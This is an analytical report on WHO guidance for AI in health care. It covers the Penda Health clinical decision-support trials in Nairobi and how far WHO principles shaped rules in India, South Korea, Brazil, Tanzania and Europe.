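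### The trials in Nairobi

Some of the best evidence on these models in real care comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic patient record and uses an OpenAI model to check what the clinician enters and warn of possible mistakes. Patients never see it. Clinical officers are health workers with a three-year diploma who see patients on their own. One of them, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed.

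*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the first large study, covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to Devex. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. Clinicians can also make fewer errors without measurably changing how many patients recover.

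The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which by then ran on GPT-4o. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days for each of the 9,347 patients analysed. It failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

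After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the other group's. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not show whether there is a small one.

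In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Their patients spent about 15 US cents less on antibiotics, while the model cost about 4 cents per patient to run.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, as saying the trial shows that AI can be integrated safely into clinical work. The journal article is more cautious. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so the results may not apply to rural or public clinics, where the tool could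 help more or fail in other ways.

The trial also complicates the WHO's concern about automation bias. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult gave its most serious warning. They rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%, and the experts thought their response was unjustified in 72%. Ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem here than accepting bad advice. But the sample included only cases with a warning, and a clinician who trusts the tool too much is more likely to go wrong when it misses a mistake and gives no warning.

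These results provide little evidence about patient chatbots, whose answers no clinician checks. Half the countries in the WHO's European region have already introduced such chatbots, according to *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* (Kluge, 2026), a speech by the region's director.

### AI that acts on its own

AI Consult only gives advice, whereas an AI agent carries out a series of steps itself and may act before anyone has read its output. In 2024 the experts expected models to write prescriptions and schedule tests automatically, but they treated this as clerical help. Most of their recommendations are about false or biased answers, not mistaken actions.

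Labrique's call in Hangzhou for oversight in proportion to risk was partly about such agents. According to the press release on WebWire, he also said health systems should rethink how they organise their work instead of simply introducing new technology. Proportionate oversight is sensible, since a clinician who must approve every rebooked appointment has less time to check changes to a drug dose.

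It also differs in emphasis from the 2024 guidance, in which the experts warned that a risk-based system could exempt products that look harmless but hurt people. They insisted that human rights standards apply whatever the risk. The two positions are compatible if those standards stay fixed and only the amount of human checking varies, but someone still has to judge the risk of each task. An agent that drops a follow-up appointment could leave a cancer untreated, even though most people would call scheduling low-risk.

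## How far have the documents shaped national rules?

The WHO's influence on national rules is hard to trace because a government can follow the guidance without acknowledging it, or write similar rules without having read it. The strongest evidence is a national text that cites the WHO and adopts its wording. A passing citation shows only that the drafters knew of the guidance. Similarity alone is the weakest evidence, because the drafters could have copied many other lists of AI principles.

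By this standard, South Korea's research guidelines show the clearest influence. India's guidelines closely resemble the WHO's but don't cite them, and the link is much less certain for Brazil and Tanzania. Of the four countries' texts, only Brazil's is binding.

### Two documents for people who apply rules

In October 2023 the WHO published *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* to cover matters that regulators can check, since they cannot approve or reject a product just by asking whether it respects human autonomy. An earlier edition, from the focus group that the ITU ran with the WHO, was presented as a discussion of regulatory concepts, not as guidance, a regulatory framework or policy (ITU, 2022).

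The document covers six areas: documentation and transparency; risk management throughout a product's life; intended use and validation; data quality; privacy and data protection; and cooperation among regulators, companies, health workers and patients. A company that wants to sell a program for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays, for example, would record how it collected and labelled the images, state which patients the program is for, and show that it works on them. It would also keep checking the program after the sale, since an update or a new group of patients can change its accuracy. The regulator would still have to decide what rate of missed cases is acceptable.

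The document on research ethics, which WHO (2026) announced on 21 September, is mainly for researchers and the committees that review their studies. It covers studies that use AI to analyse health data, use AI as a tool (to find participants, for instance), or test AI products. Many rules exempt studies of anonymous or public data from ethics review. WHO argues that such studies can still do harm, and quickly, because a finding can become a commercial product in as little as 12 months. By comparison, a new drug can take a decade or more.

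One of its examples is DeepMind's work with Britain's National Health Service, which gave DeepMind identifiable patient records without explicit consent. Both parties said patients had implicitly consented, and no ethics committee approved the project.

The WHO does not prescribe which studies a committee should review. It describes one option, sorting studies into four levels of risk. Committees would review the two highest levels, and the rest might go through a faster procedure. Committees could also ask researchers for an independent risk assessment. Committees need more training and expertise, and many now review a project before anyone understands its risks. Researchers should look for risks early, disclose the ones they know of, treat the workers who label data properly and consider what a technology will do to society. The WHO also suggests training and certifying researchers.

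Much of the remaining advice is for other bodies that can stop or correct a study: funders, data hubs, the committees that control access to data, journals, medical societies and regulators. The WHO wants them to help because AI could produce more studies than ethics committees can handle. Sharing the work for that reason is sensible, but each body may assume that another has already checked. For studies in low- and middle-income countries, the WHO also warns of "ethics dumping", the export of research to places with weaker oversight, and wants local researchers to lead more often.

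In the same report, the WHO writes that the six principles, published five years earlier, are "not yet applied" to the ethics review of AI research. Most governments have neither written nor revised national guidelines for such research, and only some committees have adopted AI principles of any kind. This is some of the most direct evidence about the principles' influence, and it deserves some weight because the WHO has little reason to understate its own influence.

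### India's ten principles

India is one of the countries that wrote guidelines. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) published its *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* in 2023. Roli Mathur, who sits in the WHO's expert group, was also one of the 14 expert members who worked on the Indian text. Yet none of its 30 references is to a WHO document, and the organisation's name appears only in the list of abbreviations, perhaps left over from an earlier draft.

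The ten Indian principles cover most of the same ground as the WHO's six:

| WHO, 2021 | Closest Indian principles, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Human autonomy | Autonomy; data privacy |
| Well-being, safety and the public interest | Safety and risk minimization; validity |
| Transparency, explainability and intelligibility | Trustworthiness |
| Responsibility and accountability | Accountability and liability |
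| Inclusiveness and equity | Accessibility, equity and inclusiveness; non-discrimination and fairness; optimization of data quality |
| Responsiveness and sustainability | No separate principle |
| No separate principle | Collaboration |

The two texts share wording and recommendations as well as headings. The WHO's experts want humans to have "full control" of health-care systems and medical decisions, and the Indian drafters want them to have "complete control". Both texts also recommend oversampling minorities and testing a system where people will use it, with separate results for different ethnic and age groups. Mathur was involved in both projects, so borrowing is the most likely explanation for at least some of the similarities. But readers can't tell from the Indian text which ideas came from the WHO.

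The main omission from the Indian document is sustainability, the WHO's sixth principle. The document requires monitoring after a system is introduced, which covers part of that principle, but it leaves out the WHO's concerns about energy use and job losses. It also treats transparency as part of trustworthiness rather than as a separate principle. The largest addition is collaboration, which includes a rule that international projects involving health data or biological samples need approval from a health ministry committee.

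Some of the Indian duties are stricter than the WHO's. After any allegation of discrimination, users should suspend the system until the manufacturer has shown a competent authority that it is free of bias. If this duty is taken literally, a single complaint could deprive a hospital of a useful tool, and no manufacturer can prove the complete absence of bias. Under the Indian guidance, the patient should also hear both opinions and choose between them when a doctor and an AI system disagree. The WHO's experts put more emphasis on the clinician's power to override the software.

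The part on ethics committees is more practical. It lists 15 special issues to examine in an AI study, such as what happens when the technology fails and whether participants can have their data erased. It also advises committees that often handle such studies to consider adding data scientists and lawyers who know both medicine and information technology.

The word "must" appears throughout the guidelines, but according to their opening, researchers, companies and hospitals only "may" follow them. The guidelines could still gain legal status. According to the ICMR, India gave earlier research guidelines that status through its rules on drugs and clinical trials.

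### South Korea, Brazil and Tanzania

South Korea's national institute of health published research ethics guidelines for health-care AI in August 2023. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), who worked on the guidelines, state in *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research* that the principles "stemmed from" the WHO's 2021 report. The guidelines have six principles, as the WHO report does, in the same order and nearly the same words. The drafters replaced intelligibility with reliability and added legal obligations to accountability.

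A six-stage framework then adapts the principles to the way researchers work. It runs from a preliminary ethics review through data collection, model development, testing and use to monitoring afterwards. The stages follow the phases of a drug trial so that institutions can use their existing review boards. Each stage has its own questions. Before using a model, for example, researchers should ask whether anyone has tested it on data from another setting and whether the data match the people it is for.

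The South Korean guidelines give researchers more practical guidance than the WHO's headings do, although the way they assign principles to stages is sometimes odd. The principle on well-being and safety applies only at the first and last stages, even though researchers put the system into use at the fifth. Kim and colleagues also concede that the guidelines depend on self-regulation, do not divide responsibilities clearly and remain untested in practice. South Korea's example therefore shows that the WHO can influence a government agency's guidelines, but it does not yet show an effect on researchers' practice.

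Brazil has gone further in law. CFM (2026), a resolution of the Federal Council of Medicine, which regulates the country's doctors, sets rules for AI in medicine. According to the Brazilian Medical Association's summary, *Inteligência Artificial na Medicina* (AMB, 2026), the rules apply to every doctor who uses, develops or contracts for an AI system. They took effect in August 2026, after doctors had 180 days to prepare, and cover systems already in use. AI may support a doctor, but the doctor remains finally responsible for every clinical decision.

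That is close to the WHO's principle of autonomy, but doctors were responsible for their decisions long before AI. The resolution opens by citing a Brazilian law of 1957 and a decree of 1958, which give the council its powers but reveal little about where the drafters found their ideas. Domingues and Urtubeny compare the resolution with international standards in *Governança setorial da inteligência artificial na medicina*, but similarities alone don't show that one text came from another. For now, the evidence shows only that Brazil's resolution resembles the WHO's guidance, though the resolution has more legal force than India's or South Korea's guidelines.

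Tanzania acted earlier than any of these countries. Its Ministry of Health published the *Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Tanzania Health Sector* in February 2022, eight months after the WHO's report. The framework is a guide for ministries, health services, researchers and training institutions, and a basis for later regulation. The WHO's report could have influenced it, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

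Many African governments have less existing regulation to build on. *Mapping the regulatory landscape of AI in healthcare in Africa* (2023) covers 12 countries, all at an early stage of regulating AI in healthcare. The rules that existed were often general technology rules or adaptations of rules for older digital tools. By 2024, 38 of the 47 countries in the WHO's African region reported having a digital health strategy, according to *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*. But such a strategy may deal mainly with electronic records and contain little about AI.

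### Influence in the other direction

The WHO's experts also took ideas from national and European debates. The term "human warranty" in the 2021 report is a translation of the French *garantie humaine*. France's national ethics committee recommended the idea in 2018, and a bioethics bill reached parliament the following year, but the law did not pass until August 2021, about five weeks after the WHO's report. Under the law, a health professional who uses a medical device based on machine learning must make sure that the patient knows about it, and the device's designers must make sure that its users can understand how it works.

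The similarity between the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and the WHO's principles is poor evidence that the WHO shaped European law. The Act requires human oversight, transparency and good data for high-risk systems, all of which the WHO had recommended. But an expert group appointed by the European Commission had published ethics guidelines in April 2019, before the WHO's group first met. The Act's preamble refers to those guidelines, whose seven requirements included human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability.

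The Indian guidelines contain traces of the same European text. The Commission's experts had defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, "both from a technical and social perspective". The ICMR calls for AI that is lawful, ethical, and reliable and valid, "both from technical and social perspectives". The guidelines also cite a Canadian protocol for AI in suicide prevention in their ethics checklist and Australia's ethics framework in their passage on privacy. The drafters evidently drew on several sources, probably including the WHO.

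The WHO also draws on rules made elsewhere. The four levels of risk in its research ethics report follow the EU's AI Act, and it presents India's guidelines to other countries as an example of how to advise ethics committees. A country that copies India's guidelines may adopt some of the WHO's ideas without knowing their source. That would make the WHO's influence harder to measure, because counting citations would understate it.

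### What European governments report

*Is your doctor's AI safe?*, a press release from the WHO's European office dated 19 November 2025, reports survey results from 50 of the region's 53 countries. The survey shows what governments have put in place, whether or not they drew on WHO guidance. AI helps with diagnosis in 32 of the countries (64%), but only four (8%) have a national strategy for AI in health, and another seven are preparing one.

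Only 8% of the countries have standards for who is responsible when AI in health care causes harm, and 86% named legal uncertainty as a barrier to using it. Twenty-six countries have chosen priorities for AI in health, but only a quarter of countries have set aside funds for them.

In his July 2026 speech in Lisbon, Kluge drew on the same survey and added that almost 40% of countries have no ethical guidance on AI in health. Only one in five countries teaches health professionals about AI before they qualify, and one in four trains them on the job. These figures are more troubling than the shortage of strategies, because staff who have never learned how a system fails are poorly prepared to oversee it.

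Kluge treated the lack of an AI strategy for health as the lack of a plan to govern AI responsibly. This goes too far, because a country may have a general AI strategy, and the 27 EU members also have the AI Act. Nearly three-quarters of EU members use AI in diagnosis, according to UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*. Its EU data date from between June 2024 and March 2025, so some of the gaps may have narrowed since.

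If almost 40% of countries have no ethical guidance, roughly 60% have some, but the published figures do not show how much of it draws on the WHO's. After four years of WHO guidance, most countries in a relatively rich region still lacked the strategies and liability rules that the WHO recommends.

### Is guidance without enforcement worth having?

This may be partly because the guidance is hard to put into practice. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, compared 19 frameworks for governing AI in health, including both WHO documents. Two reviewers scored each framework from 1 to 7 on its topic, participants, methods, recommendations and "implementability", which includes cost, obstacles and whether the advice would work elsewhere.

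The 2024 guidance had the highest overall score of the 19 frameworks, 77%, and the 2021 report scored 57%. The reviewers rated both as high quality. The 2024 guidance did better partly because it explained its methods more fully. But it scored only 2 out of 7 on implementability, and the 2021 report scored 3. Such low scores were common, with 17 of the 19 frameworks scoring 3 or less.

The scores measure what the documents contain, not whether any hospital or ministry managed to use them. Some of the reviewers' other judgements are also doubtful. Alami and colleagues write that none of the international frameworks addresses data quality, but the 2024 guidance makes developers responsible for the quality of their training data. The reviewers also do not credit that guidance with addressing monitoring, although it calls for independent audits once a model is in wide use. Still, the low marks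 for implementability fit the earlier complaint that the six principles are too abstract.

*Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, from February 2026, makes a similar criticism, calling frameworks such as the WHO's "largely aspirational". HealthAI, an organisation that helps countries regulate AI in health, puts more emphasis on enforcement. It argues in a 2025 report, cited in Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*, that governments must turn voluntary frameworks into enforceable national rules. Companies have little reason to spend money on following a principle if they lose nothing by ignoring it.

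The case for guidance is that a ministry with few experts can start from a text that specialists have already debated. The WHO says that Member States, ethics committees and researchers asked for the report on research ethics. South Korea's drafters adopted the six principles largely unchanged, so they could concentrate on the questions that researchers should ask at each stage.

But South Korea had experts of its own, and by the end of 2022 it had authorised 149 medical devices that use AI. India too had a national research council with long experience of writing ethics guidelines. The argument is about countries without such institutions, where the evidence is thinnest. Tanzania's framework shows that a poorer country can produce one early, but it does not show that the WHO made this easier or that the framework changed what hospitals buy.

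The two views are less opposed than they sound, because guidance can lead to enforceable rules. India's earlier research guidelines acquired legal status, and Brazil's medical council could bind doctors without waiting for a new law on AI. Both countries already had an institution with the power to make such rules binding. A health ministry without a capable regulator can quickly copy the WHO's principles, but it will still have nobody to inspect a product or order a hospital to stop using it.
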